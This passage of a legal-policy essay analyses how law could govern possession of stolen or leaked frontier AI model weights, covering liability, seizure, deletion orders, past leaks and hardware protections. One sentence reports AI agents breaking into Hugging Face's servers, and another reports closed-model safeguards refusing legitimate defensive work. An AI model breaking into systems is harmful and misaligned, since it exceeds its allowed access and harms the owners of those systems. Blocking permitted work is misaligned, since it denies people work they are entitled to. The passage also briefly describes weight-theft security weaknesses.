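Someone who only stores an unlawfully exported item is better protected than FedEx was, because they can't be given even a civil fine unless they knew of the violation. Export law imposes strict liability mainly on businesses that move goods.

This is a good model for weights. A licensed company that let its permit lapse or kept a backup at an unapproved site could face a civil fine without proof of fault, but its staff could go to prison only if fault were proved. People outside the licensing system would be fined only if they knew, or had good reason to know, what they had. The export statute also allows the department to set fines based on how culpable the violator was and how well they cooperated. That helps careful companies but gives officials a lot of discretion, and a due-diligence defence would be more predictable.

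The formula for the maximum fine is less suitable. If a thief gives Heron away, twice the value of the transaction may be zero, and $374,474 is tiny compared with the cost of developing a frontier model. Even for ordinary exports, testimony from the US Department of Commerce (2026) called the financial penalties inadequate and compared them with penalties of about $1.2 million per violation under the law on arms exports. A bill, US Congress' *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, would raise the civil maximum to $1.2 million or four times the value of the transaction. A House committee approved it 44–0 in April 2026, according to Congress Docket's *H.R. 5853*. That fine would still be small for a leading laboratory but ruinous for a student, so a law on weights should probably link the maximum to a company's revenue.

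### Leaked weights as trade secrets

The developer of a private model can already sue some holders of stolen copies. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily work it out. The weights of an unreleased frontier model fit this definition well.

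A person is liable for acquiring a trade secret if they knew, or had reason to know, that somebody had obtained it improperly. Someone who buys Heron cheaply from an anonymous seller has reason to know this, but someone who downloads it from an ordinary website under the name "legal assistant" probably does not.

Suppose a university downloads the mislabelled file in March, and in June the developer sends it convincing evidence that the file is Heron. The university owes nothing for what it did before June. It becomes liable if it then keeps running the model or gives anyone else a copy, because the Act also covers people who use or disclose a secret once they have reason to know its origin. The developer could claim its losses and the university's gains, and if the university had acted wilfully and maliciously, the court could award up to twice that amount on top.

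The university's liability is less clear if it stopped using Heron but left the file on a disk. The Act covers acquiring, using and disclosing a secret, and keeping one is not obviously any of these. The developer could ask for an injunction against future use, but a possession licence would deal with the stored file directly.

Courts can be lenient with defendants who acquired a trade secret innocently. In exceptional cases, an American court can let the defendant keep using the secret in return for a royalty. The European Union's 2016 directive on trade secrets allows compensation in place of an injunction if the defendant originally had no reason to know that the source was acting unlawfully and an injunction would cause disproportionate harm. This would be a poor remedy for licensed weights, because a defendant could pay the developer a fair royalty and still have no government licence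 to hold the model.

Trade-secret law also becomes less useful as a leak spreads. In the California case *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*, an industry group tried to stop a man from posting a program that decrypted DVDs. An appeal court ruled against the group in 2004, because the program had probably spread so widely before the trial court's injunction that the information in it was no longer secret. But the court accepted that a brief or obscure posting might not destroy a secret. If ten people on a private forum have Heron, the developer can probably still sue an eleventh who downloads it knowing it was stolen. After 100,000 downloads, the developer probably can't sue the next downloader, although the original thief still owes damages for destroying the secret.

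In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody posted them publicly about a week later. A licensing law would still apply after such a leak, but there would be less reason to enforce it.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Stealing trade secrets is also a federal crime in the United States. The statute covers anyone who possesses a secret knowing that it was stolen, if they intend to use it for the economic benefit of someone other than the owner and know or intend that this will injure the owner. This comes quite close to making it an offence to possess stolen weights, but it does not cover someone who keeps a copy out of curiosity or plans an attack with no economic purpose.

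The best-known AI prosecution concerned Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. He uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal account in 2022 and 2023 while pursuing work with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he founded. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes the material as covering Google's AI chips, the software that coordinates thousands of them, and a custom network card. The description does not mention model weights. Ding took information about how to build a system for training and running models, so his company would still have needed to buy chips and train its own model, whereas a thief with finished weights could skip the training.

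In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. According to the order quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors had not proved that between May 2022 and April 2023 Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. There was evidence that he later applied to a Chinese government talent programme. An offence of possessing weights would make the timing easier to prove, because possession continues. A person who learned in December that a copy was stolen, and kept it, could be guilty from then on.

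Each trade-secret count carried up to 10 years in prison. Ding's sentence was one day short of 12 months, with two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard sentencing range was zero to six months, which the judge thought did not reflect the seriousness of the theft. It gives the fine as $25,000, while Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives it as $2,500. The government has appealed to restore the espionage convictions, and Ding has appealed the remaining ones, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

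In October 2026, the State Department also sanctioned Ding's company for having "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" the theft, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). It sanctioned the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three related firms too, saying MiraclePlus had given Ding's company seed money. MiraclePlus denies investing and says nobody contacted it beforehand, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Sanctions can reach foreign companies that an American court may never try, but a company that did nothing wrong has to clear its name after the penalty has begun. A regulator with similar powers over people who fund or profit from unlicensed copies should have to give them a prompt hearing.

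### Copyright in the weights

It is unclear whether copyright protects model weights. Meta claimed copyright when it asked the software-hosting site GitHub to remove a tool for downloading the leaked LLaMA weights, but no court ruled on the claim, and no leading decision elsewhere appears to have settled the question.

American copyright requires a human author. Engineers choose the training data and design the network, which may involve creative decisions, but an algorithm sets the individual weights. British law treats the person who made the arrangements necessary to create a computer-generated work as its author. A developer would still have to persuade a court that billions of numbers are a literary work or another protected kind of work.

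If copyright exists in model weights, it could be harsher on an innocent downloader than trade-secret law. In the United States, making an infringing copy is unlawful even if the person didn't know it infringed, though innocence can reduce the damages. British law also imposes civil liability on a business for possessing a copy that it knows or has reason to believe is infringing. This knowledge standard is a sensible one for commercial holders of unlicensed weights, and a legislature could adopt it without waiting for the courts to decide who owns copyright in the weights.

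### When a stolen copy causes harm

Suppose a cloud company in London holds Heron under a licence. A thief copies the weights and sells them to a criminal, who uses the model to attack a hospital's computers. The hospital loses £50 million. Police also find that a collector bought a copy from the same thief but never ran it.

| Defendant | Hospital's most likely claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
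| Attacker who used Heron | Deliberate wrongdoing | Finding the attacker and any money |
| Thief who sold the weights | Taking part in the attack, or negligence | Proving what the thief knew or should have expected |
| Collector with an unused copy | Probably none | The copy did not cause the harm |
| Licensed cloud company | Negligent security | Proving carelessness, and the criminals' own responsibility |

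The collector has broken the licensing law, but that does not automatically make him liable to the hospital. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient became paralysed after treatment by a chiropractor who had no medical licence. New York's highest court held that the missing licence did not prove negligence, and that the patient still had to show that the treatment was careless and had caused the injury. By the same reasoning, the collector should pay a fine to the state, and he should owe the hospital damages only if his copy contributed to the attack.

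The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill, would treat a deployer as the developer if it substantially modified or intentionally misused a system, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. Someone who fine-tuned a stolen copy of Heron to attack hospitals should bear at least as much responsibility as the original developer. But it may be hard to make them pay, because criminals often have no money or cannot be found.

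The hospital would therefore probably sue the cloud company. English courts do not usually hold people responsible for a stranger's deliberate crime, but they make exceptions, such as when the defendant has created a danger that others might foreseeably exploit. If the licence required two people to approve every download and the company let one administrator approve downloads alone, the breach would be good evidence of negligence. If the company met every condition and the thief still got in, the claim would probably fail and the hospital would bear its own loss.

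### Should the licensed holder pay without fault?

The oldest precedent for making the company pay even if it was not careless is *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). A mill owner had contractors build a reservoir, and its water burst through old mine workings into a neighbour's coal mine. The House of Lords held the owner liable even though he was not personally careless. The rule covers people who use their land in an unusual way and bring onto it something likely to do harm if it escapes. They are liable for the damage if it does escape.

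The rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* on escapes from land fits stolen weights badly, although the theft resembles an escape in the everyday sense. In 2003, the House of Lords confirmed that the rule protects interests in land and does not cover personal injury. The rule also has an exception for the acts of strangers. In *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), the occupier of a building was not liable for a flood after somebody deliberately blocked a washbasin and left the tap running. Australia's High Court absorbed the rule into ordinary negligence in 1994.

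American law has a broader category of abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Courts consider whether an activity creates a serious risk that reasonable care cannot remove, how common the activity is, and whether its value outweighs the danger. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has argued that training and deploying some advanced AI systems should fall into this category. His work mainly concerns harm from systems that developers build and deploy, so it supports liability for a stolen copy only indirectly.

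Explosives are a closer comparison. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up a storage magazine near Anchorage, apparently to hide an earlier theft, and damaged buildings up to two miles away. The Alaska Supreme Court held that the companies responsible for the magazine were strictly liable, because attracting criminals was one of the dangers of storing explosives. But a federal appeals court rejected claims by victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing against a company that had made ammonium nitrate, reasoning that the bombers' crime broke the chain of causation. Heron resembles both cases. Thieves took it from a store that was supposed to be secure, as in Alaska, but criminals did the harm elsewhere with a product that has many lawful uses, as in Oklahoma.

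An economic reason to prefer strict liability is that it discourages companies from keeping copies that create more expected harm than profit. Suppose each site that holds Heron has a 1% chance of a theft each year, even with reasonable security, and a theft causes $200 million of harm on average. Each site then creates an expected loss of $2 million a year. If the company is liable only for negligence, courts will usually examine whether its security was adequate, which they do well, but they will rarely ask whether it needed another copy. A careful company therefore has no financial reason to close a site that earns it $500,000 a year. Under strict liability, it would close the site.

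The criminals chose to cause the harm, which is a reason to make them pay first. It is a weaker reason to leave the loss with the hospital, since theft is one of the main risks that a licence for private weights exists to control. Nuclear law already works this way. The 1963 Vienna Convention on nuclear damage makes the operator of an installation liable without fault, and its time limits expressly cover accidents involving stolen material, allowing claims up to 20 years after the theft. It also requires operators to have insurance and lets countries cap operators' liability.

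Insurance would be harder to arrange for weights. Insurers have little experience with thefts on which to base premiums, and the same security flaw could expose many licence holders at once. A catastrophic loss could exceed both the policy's limit and the company's assets. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that without liability, insurance is unlikely to make companies bear the costs of their risks. They are right about the incentive, since a company has little reason to insure against a loss that falls on someone else. For disasters too large to insure, Weil has proposed punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal a similar danger. This would work for thefts only if some of them caused modest harm before one caused a disaster.

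Causation is the hardest problem. If five companies hold identical copies of Heron, the hospital may be unable to show which company the thief stole from. The authority could require small, distinctive changes in each licensed copy, although later compression or fine-tuning might remove them. The hospital would also have to show that the attack depended on Heron. If the attacker could have done the same thing with a published model, the theft did not cause the loss, and this defence will become stronger as published models improve.

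### Civil rules in the model bills

According to thezvi, the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would have given AI developers a duty of care and made them strictly, jointly and severally liable, with an exception for "bona fide error" (a genuine mistake). Private individuals and public authorities could have sued, and courts could have awarded punitive damages. A developer could not have defended itself by arguing that its model was open source or that nobody had foreseen its misaligned behaviour. The agency could also have required insurance as a condition of a permit.

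Joint and several liability lets a victim recover the whole loss from any one of the people responsible. If a court held the thief, the attacker and the cloud company liable for the hospital's £50 million loss, and the criminals had no money, the company would pay all of it. This protects victims, but it could leave a company owing a very large sum for a minor security lapse.

The exception for genuine error could considerably weaken the bill's strict liability. American debt-collection law has a similar defence, which requires the defendant to show that the mistake was unintentional and happened despite procedures reasonably designed to prevent it. If courts read the AI bill in the same way, a careful company would have something close to a due-diligence defence. It might then avoid paying for a theft, but only if a court accepted that being robbed was an "error". thezvi supports civil liability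 in principle but suspects that this version goes too far. According to the Center for AI Policy, the 2025 successor would set a standard of care and rules on liability for AI-related damage.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a newer model bill for US states, is stricter with developers and more lenient with everyone else. It would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. Developers would be liable, even without fault, for catastrophes such as those that kill at least 100 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The bill has no express exception for stolen models, though a developer could argue that its role was too remote from the harm.

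The bill would exempt cloud hosts, universities and ordinary users from liability. If a cloud company's bad security let a thief steal Heron, the developer could have to pay for the resulting catastrophe, while the cloud company would owe nothing under the bill. The bill would also void any contract that required the cloud company to indemnify the developer. Victims could still sue the cloud company under other laws, but they would have to prove negligence. Under a possession licence, liability for a theft should begin with the holder who lost the copy, because that company controls its security.

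Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, takes nearly the opposite approach. Developers could opt in to certification by government-authorised private bodies and in return be protected from tort liability when customers misused their models. It is unclear whether this protection would cover a stolen copy, since a thief is not a customer. It probably should not, because a certified developer that could not be sued for losing its weights would have less reason to guard them.

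For private weights, the nuclear rules offer a better compromise than any of these bills. The licensed holder would be liable even without fault, but its liability would be capped, claims would have a deadline, and insurance would be compulsory. A company should lose the cap if its security was careless. It should also lose the cap if it hid a theft, because strict liability might otherwise encourage companies to do so.

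## Copying, seizing and deleting weights

A claim for compensation may take years, but in the first days after a theft, the authorities would want to recover the stolen copies, or at least stop anyone from using them. Police routinely seize guns and drugs, but weights are harder to recover because a thief can copy them in an afternoon, and seizing one copy leaves the others intact.

### Guns, drugs and viruses

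| | Gun | Drug | Virus sample | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of another copy | Parts, tools and labour | Ingredients and laboratory work | Living cells, equipment and skill | Storage space and a few hours |
| Does the giver lose it? | Yes | Yes | Not if the giver keeps some to grow | No |
| Traceability | Serial number, marks on fired bullets | Impurities may link batches | Genetic sequence may point to a source | Numbers identify the model, but exact copies are all alike |
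| What seizure achieves | Removes that gun | Removes those doses | Removes that sample | Removes that copy |
| Proof of destruction | An official can watch someone crush it | An official can weigh it and watch it burn | Possible for a known vial, not for a hidden one | Possible for a known disk, not for a hidden copy |

The closest comparison to model weights is a virus, because a laboratory can post a vial to a colleague and grow more from what it keeps. Weights are easier to copy and store, however. Growing a virus takes living cells and trained staff, the virus may mutate as it multiplies, and samples can spoil when a freezer fails, while copies of a weights file are all identical and need no care.

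Agents that multiply are also hard to trace to a person. After somebody posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001, the FBI traced the spores to a flask that many people had used at an army laboratory in Maryland. In 2011 a scientific committee found the genetic evidence for this link weaker than the Justice Department had claimed. A hash can match an exact copy of Heron far more reliably, but it can't show which holder lost the file.

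The United States already licenses the possession of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, called select agents. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Registration and related security risk assessments* prohibits possessing, using or transferring one without a certificate of registration, unless an exemption applies. The Attorney General assesses the security risk posed by the applicant organisation, the people who control it and a named Responsible Official, although public bodies, including accredited public universities, are exempt from part of this check. Each certificate covers specific agents and activities at one location, which can be a room, a building or a group of buildings. It lasts at most three years, and the holder needs approval before changing anything. Knowingly possessing a select agent without the required registration is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

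This is very close to licensing a named company to hold a named model at a named site. The record-keeping is also worth copying. For animal diseases, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Records* requires a laboratory to keep an accurate inventory of the agents in long-term storage. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Inventory of Select Agents and Toxins* tells laboratories to match each stored sample to a written record and to note what finally happened to it, including destruction. Inspectors can check the samples against the records.

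Even so, an inventory lists only the samples that somebody knows about. In 2014, staff clearing out a cold room near Washington found vials of smallpox from the 1950s, although only two laboratories were supposed to have the virus under an international agreement. People had forgotten about the vials, and it is even easier to lose track of a file that a backup program copied without anyone noticing.

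### How quickly copies multiply

A model with one trillion weights stored at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A connection that carries 1 gigabit (one billion bits) per second can copy it in 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. At four bits per weight, the file is 0.5 terabytes and takes about 1.1 hours to copy. A security team that noticed the transfer the next morning would be too late to stop it.

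If every holder passed on one copy every 4.4 hours, a single copy would become 1,024 in less than two days. Real sharing would probably be slower, since few people want such a large file, but police would still be looking for a growing number of copies.

Suppose investigators have a 90% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others. Their chance of finding all n copies is 0.9ⁿ, which is 35% for 10 copies and 0.5% for 50. On average, they would miss one of the 10 or five of the 50. To have a 90% chance of finding all 50, they would need a 99.8% chance of finding each one.

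In a real investigation, finding one copy would change the chance of finding the others. A seized phone might show who else received the file, which would raise the chance of recovering every copy above these figures. But the copy that police miss probably belongs to the most careful holder, who may also be the most dangerous.

A missed copy can replace all the others, but its holder still needs hardware to run it. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 2-terabyte version would fill 25 H100s and leave no room for the model's working data. The four-bit version fits on a single server with eight H100s. If none of the five people the police missed can buy or rent such a server, the search has prevented most of the misuse without finding every copy. Investigators should therefore start with the holders who have the hardware. Hardware will become less of a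 barrier as chips improve, and people can already run large models slowly on cheaper machines.

### What happened after past leaks

No developer appears to have recovered a set of weights once many people had it. Meta's LLaMA was the first proprietary model from a major technology company to leak to the public, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. In 2023, a user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent, a small file that let people download the model in pieces from each other's computers, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Meta did not deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers, but it also started sending takedown requests.

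One of these requests, Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023), was the copyright complaint about a download tool on GitHub. Other users had copied the tool, so GitHub applied the notice to 403 repositories, or project folders, at once. This was a very effective way to remove the tool, but it did not affect the torrent or the weights that people had already downloaded.

In a letter to Meta that June, published by the U.S. Senate (2023), Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley complained that anyone in the world could now get LLaMA without oversight. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and what it had done to track the copies. They feared fraud and malware, but the uses they cited were mild, such as writing Tinder profiles and automating conversations on the app. These examples are weak evidence about what would follow a leak today, because LLaMA was far less capable than current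 frontier models. A month after the letter, Meta published the next version for almost anyone to download.

The French company Mistral made little effort to contain a leak of one of its models. In January 2024, somebody posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, and a link soon appeared on 4chan. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reported that Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, had confirmed that an employee of an early customer leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster might consider crediting Mistral, and did not demand the model's removal. By then another user had converted the file to an unquantised format. The leak came from someone whose employer had permission to hold the weights, so a licensing authority would need to check customers'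 security as well as the developer's.

Developers can't reliably withdraw weights they have published. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required safety test. Several people had already downloaded the model and reposted it on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

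A longer warning can make removal even less effective. In May 2025, the model-sharing site Civitai, under pressure from payment processors, announced a ban on models made to imitate real people. It gave the original uploaders a short time before their models disappeared. Users organised to save the models, and more than 5,000 reappeared on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. These were image generators, which are much easier to store than a frontier language model. Still, a government that announced a future ban on a published model should expect people to download it before the deadline. Advance notice makes more sense for private weights, because the authority already knows the few holders.

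Removing published weights can also hurt people who use them for defence. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on closed models had misclassified its work as an attack (CBS News, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*). Security teams that complied with an order to delete such models everywhere would lose them, while criminals would keep their copies.

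Unauthorised access to a hosted model is easier to end, because the developer can shut the intruders out. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in April that the group had apparently gained access to Mythos by guessing its location. Access alone does not give anyone the weights, although the headline calls the incident a leak.

### Seizing devices and copying data

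A search warrant lets police take a laptop or disk, and the suspect immediately loses the copy of the weights on it, even if it is encrypted. Encryption may, however, make it harder for prosecutors to prove later what the device held. The seizure doesn't affect a backup in another building or a second copy on a rented server. If the suspect can still log in to that server from a phone, they still have access to the weights.

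Police can't sensibly carry away the servers of a large cloud provider, because hundreds of unrelated customers may depend on them. American rules let a judge authorise officers to copy stored data instead and examine it later. This preserves the evidence, but it leaves the suspect's file in place and gives police another copy. That is harmless for most crimes, but with Heron it would have added to the number of copies investigators were trying to reduce. A warrant for weights should therefore come with an order for the provider to lock the customer's account, and police should have to guard their copy at least as well as a licence holder would.

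American courts have let the FBI delete files remotely. In 2021, the FBI got a court's permission to remove malicious programs that hackers had installed on hundreds of email servers in the United States. It copied the programs as evidence and then deleted them without first getting each owner's consent. The same method could remove weights from a connected computer that agents could lawfully reach. That would be more controversial, because the servers' owners did not want the hackers' programs, while someone who has paid for a model may believe that a licence covers it.

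A developer whose private weights leak can ask an American court to order their seizure without warning the defendant. The Defend Trade Secrets Act allows this only in extraordinary circumstances, when it is necessary to stop a secret from spreading. The developer has to show, among other things, that the defendant would evade an ordinary injunction, obtained the secret improperly or conspired to do so, and has the material. The court must keep any seized disk off the internet unless both sides agree otherwise, and it must hold a hearing within seven days. The procedure suits a case against a thief with one hard drive, but not a case against a university that downloaded a mislabelled file in good faith.

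Forfeiture makes the loss permanent by transferring property to the state. In February 2026, the *Indictment* (2026) of three Silicon Valley engineers for trade-secret theft and obstruction included a request for forfeiture. The trade-secret provisions cover stolen material, equipment used in the crime and the proceeds. The court normally orders the stolen material to be destroyed or disposed of afterwards. If a defendant has spent the proceeds, prosecutors can take other assets worth the same amount, such as a house, but this does not recover a missing copy of Heron.

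The same case illustrates the risk of relying on promises to delete. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged*, the stolen files ended up on several personal and work devices, and the defendants gave the companies false signed affidavits about what they had done. These are allegations and do not concern weights, but a regulator that accepts a signed statement as its only proof of deletion runs the same risk, because the statement comes from the person it has most reason to doubt.

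### Orders to delete

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made companies delete models as well as data. In 2021, it ordered the photo-storage company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models developed with users' photographs, and to confirm this in a sworn statement. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without their parents' permission.

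These orders cover the trained model, where a company could keep the benefit of improper data even after the original data was seized. But the FTC enforces laws on unfair and deceptive business practices, privacy and similar matters, and keeping an unlicensed copy of Heron does not obviously breach any of them. The orders also bind only the company in the case, so they would not require a stranger who had already downloaded its model to delete it.

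Britain's new image deletion orders are aimed at individuals. Section 102 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets a court make one when sentencing someone for certain intimate-image offences, as Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) explains. The order can require the offender to delete the image and take down any version they posted online. It can also cover other intimate images of the same victim that the offender possesses or controls, according to the Home Office's human rights memorandum, *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). A judge does not have to make an order, but must give reasons for not making one about the image in the case. Disobeying an order without a reasonable excuse carries up to five years in prison.

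Most of this could carry over to a deletion order for weights. The order could cover every version of a model under the offender's control, including copies in cloud accounts that police have not found. If the offender kept a copy, the prosecution would have to prove only the breach, not the theft again. The order should also keep the Act's rule that deleted data must be irrecoverable.

However, the British order requires a conviction, and an innocent holder of weights may not have committed a crime, so the state would also need a civil order. The Home Office argued that its orders were a proportionate control on property, partly because they apply only to convicted offenders. A government could not use that argument against a hospital with a mislabelled file. A civil order should therefore require evidence that the file is dangerous, let the holder challenge the order quickly and perhaps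 provide compensation.

Websites can also remove copies. The *Recommendations* of the NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, suggest that the government could make platforms keep restricted weights off their sites. Kingsley Napley notes that British law already gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images reported as shared without consent, and will let ministers create a register of hash codes so that internet companies can recognise known images. For weights, 48 hours is too long, because if each copy takes 4.4 hours to make, the number of copies could double ten times before the deadline. A register of hashes would also miss altered copies.

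### Seizure in an emergency

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would have let the US president declare an emergency over a national security risk from AI. As thezvi describes it, the president could then seize model weights, suspend permits, restrict access to hardware or stop frontier AI work altogether. An emergency could last up to a year without further approval from Congress.

This is the only one of these powers designed for weights, and it doesn't require proof that the holder did anything wrong. It would be strongest against a company whose data centres the government already knew about. "Seize" could mean taking a copy, locking the company out of its own servers or both, but only the lockout would end the company's control of the model. If the worry is that the model might escape or reach people who would misuse it, a government copy would give thieves another target.

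The objection is that a president could invent or exaggerate an emergency to take over a rival's technology. thezvi dislikes states of emergency but argues that a government facing an imminent AI disaster would act anyway, and that written rules for this are better than none. That is a fair argument for some emergency power, but the power doesn't need to last a full year. A shorter period with quick court review would still let officials isolate the servers on the first day.

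None of this would recover a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. The NTIA warns that once an open-weight model has an ability, removing that ability completely from the models in circulation may be impossible. It therefore recommends monitoring how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, because restrictions work best during that gap.

### Copies abroad

A court can most easily reach a foreign copy through somebody it has power over. If a London company rents a server in Iceland, a British court can order the company to delete Heron from it, and can punish the directors if they refuse. American law requires cloud providers under US jurisdiction to hand over customers' data in response to a valid warrant, even if the server is abroad. But handing over the data produces another copy, and the authorities still need a way to make the provider delete the original.

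If nobody in their own country controls the copy, the authorities have to ask for help from the country where it is stored. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, which more than 70 countries have joined, requires each member to have powers to copy data on computers in its territory and to remove that data or make it inaccessible. Members also have to help each other with searches. Iceland, Britain and the United States belong to the convention, while China and Russia do not.

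Even a country willing to help a foreign investigation may be unable to, because many countries will search property for a foreign government only if the conduct is also a crime under their own law. No country appears to have a general offence of holding frontier weights without a licence. Police could still rely on the original hacking or theft, but that may not cover someone who obtained the weights later. The NTIA also says that limits on distributing weights depend largely on other countries agreeing to similar ones. A country that wanted a possession licence would have good reason to negotiate matching rules with its main partners before prosecuting anyone.

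### Weights that need approved hardware

Since recovery is unreliable, a licence should be designed to make a stolen copy useless from the beginning. MIRI's *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024), a submission by an AI safety research institute in California, describes hardware-specific models, which would run only on certain machines, so a thief would need one of those machines too. MIRI thinks that without such methods there is probably no way to regain control of weights that are widely available.

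In the most developed version, the developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key separately. Before the model runs, the server's chips produce a signed statement of the server's hardware and software. A key server checks the statement and releases the key only to an approved machine, which decrypts the weights inside a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. This is called confidential computing, and Google has used it to offer its Gemini models on servers in customers' own buildings. It would also suit the hospital with a sealed copy of Heron.

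Hardware locks are useful but imperfect. In 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that an attacker with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD systems, and that this could also undermine the checks on Nvidia's AI chips. The manufacturers mostly design these features to resist software attacks, not attacks by someone who can open the machine. An authority should therefore treat hardware locks as a second barrier inside a guarded building, not as a good reason to let a holder keep frontier weights somewhere insecure.

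Hardware locks also have to be in place before the theft. They can't protect an unencrypted copy left over from training or a model that a developer has published in the ordinary way. MIRI also describes models that resist fine-tuning for dangerous tasks, but that resistance would not help if the model could already do those tasks when it leaked.

### Limits on outgoing data

A data centre can restrict how fast data leaves the part of its network where the weights are. If the limit were 1 megabit per second, a thousandth of the speed in the earlier example, copying the 2-terabyte file would take about 185 days. The four-bit version would take 46 days. A guard or a monitoring program would have weeks to detect a transfer that would otherwise finish overnight.

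Such a low limit can be practical because text takes up far less data than weights. One megabit per second allows about 125,000 characters of plain English each second. A popular chatbot sends much more than that, so its developer would need a higher limit or separate limits for different servers. Images and video would use up the allowance quickly.

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits of this kind. There is little public evidence about how well they work against a determined thief, and companies have good reason not to publish the details. The arithmetic is sound, but it applies only to the network connections that the limit covers, so a licence would also need rules about who can remove a disk from the building.

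### Records of copies

The select-agent rules are a reasonable template for keeping records. A licence holder could number each stored copy of Heron and log where it is, who can open it, and when anyone moves or deletes it. Temporary copies that the servers create while running the model would not need separate entries. The storage system should keep the log automatically, because busy engineers will soon make mistakes if they keep it by hand.

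The log would be more useful if each customer's copy also carried its own watermark. Mistral's leaked model had a watermark, which did not stop the leak. Mensch knew that the source was a customer's employee, but he did not say whether the watermark had helped to identify them.

MIRI notes that weights become harder to protect as more organisations and devices hold them, so an authority could also ask applicants why they need another site.

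The best evidence of deletion would come from combining the records with encryption. If a company encrypts every copy from the start and keeps the only key in a secure device, it can make all the copies unreadable at once by destroying that key. NIST, the American standards body, accepts this as a way of erasing data when the company has managed the keys properly. An inspector could watch the company destroy the key, then check the log for any copy that left the system unencrypted. This can't prove that nobody kept a secret copy, but it gives the authority evidence it can check instead of relying only on the company's word.

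## Free expression, vagueness and open research

A file of weights can be as dangerous as a virus sample, but it is also information, and people use language models to write. This makes a state's power to require a licence to possess weights less certain. In the United States, the main obstacle is the First Amendment, which prohibits laws "abridging the freedom of speech".

### The argument that weights are speech

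American courts faced a similar question in the 1990s over encryption software. Daniel Bernstein needed an export licence to publish the source code (the version people write and read) of his encryption program, Snuffle. In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other. The licence requirement was therefore an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before speaking. The court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the rehearing never happened.

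In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can.

Supporters of open models think similar limits apply to weights. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), submitted to a federal agency, argued that the First Amendment restricts the government's power to limit the publication and use of open models. The digital rights group CDT (2024) told the same agency that the First Amendment might require it to tailor its policies on open models.

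The best-known case on possession is *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969). Police searching Robert Stanley's home for evidence of illegal betting found obscene films. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction for possessing them, although the state could still punish people for selling such films. A student with a language model on her own computer could argue that the same protection covers her. However, the Court said its decision did not stop states from banning possession of drugs, guns or stolen goods, and it left open the question of defence secrets. In 1990 it upheld a ban on possessing child abuse images at home. *Stanley* also depended heavily on the privacy of the home, so it would give a cloud company little protection.

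A better argument may be that a language model is a tool for producing speech, whether or not its weights are speech. In 1983, the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on newspapers' ink and paper because it burdened the press, even though ink is not speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that people produce with language models, as an amplified form of their own speech. The government could reply that people without a licence can still write with a smaller model or through an API. That reply is weaker if the government can also make a company switch off its API, as it did in June 2026.

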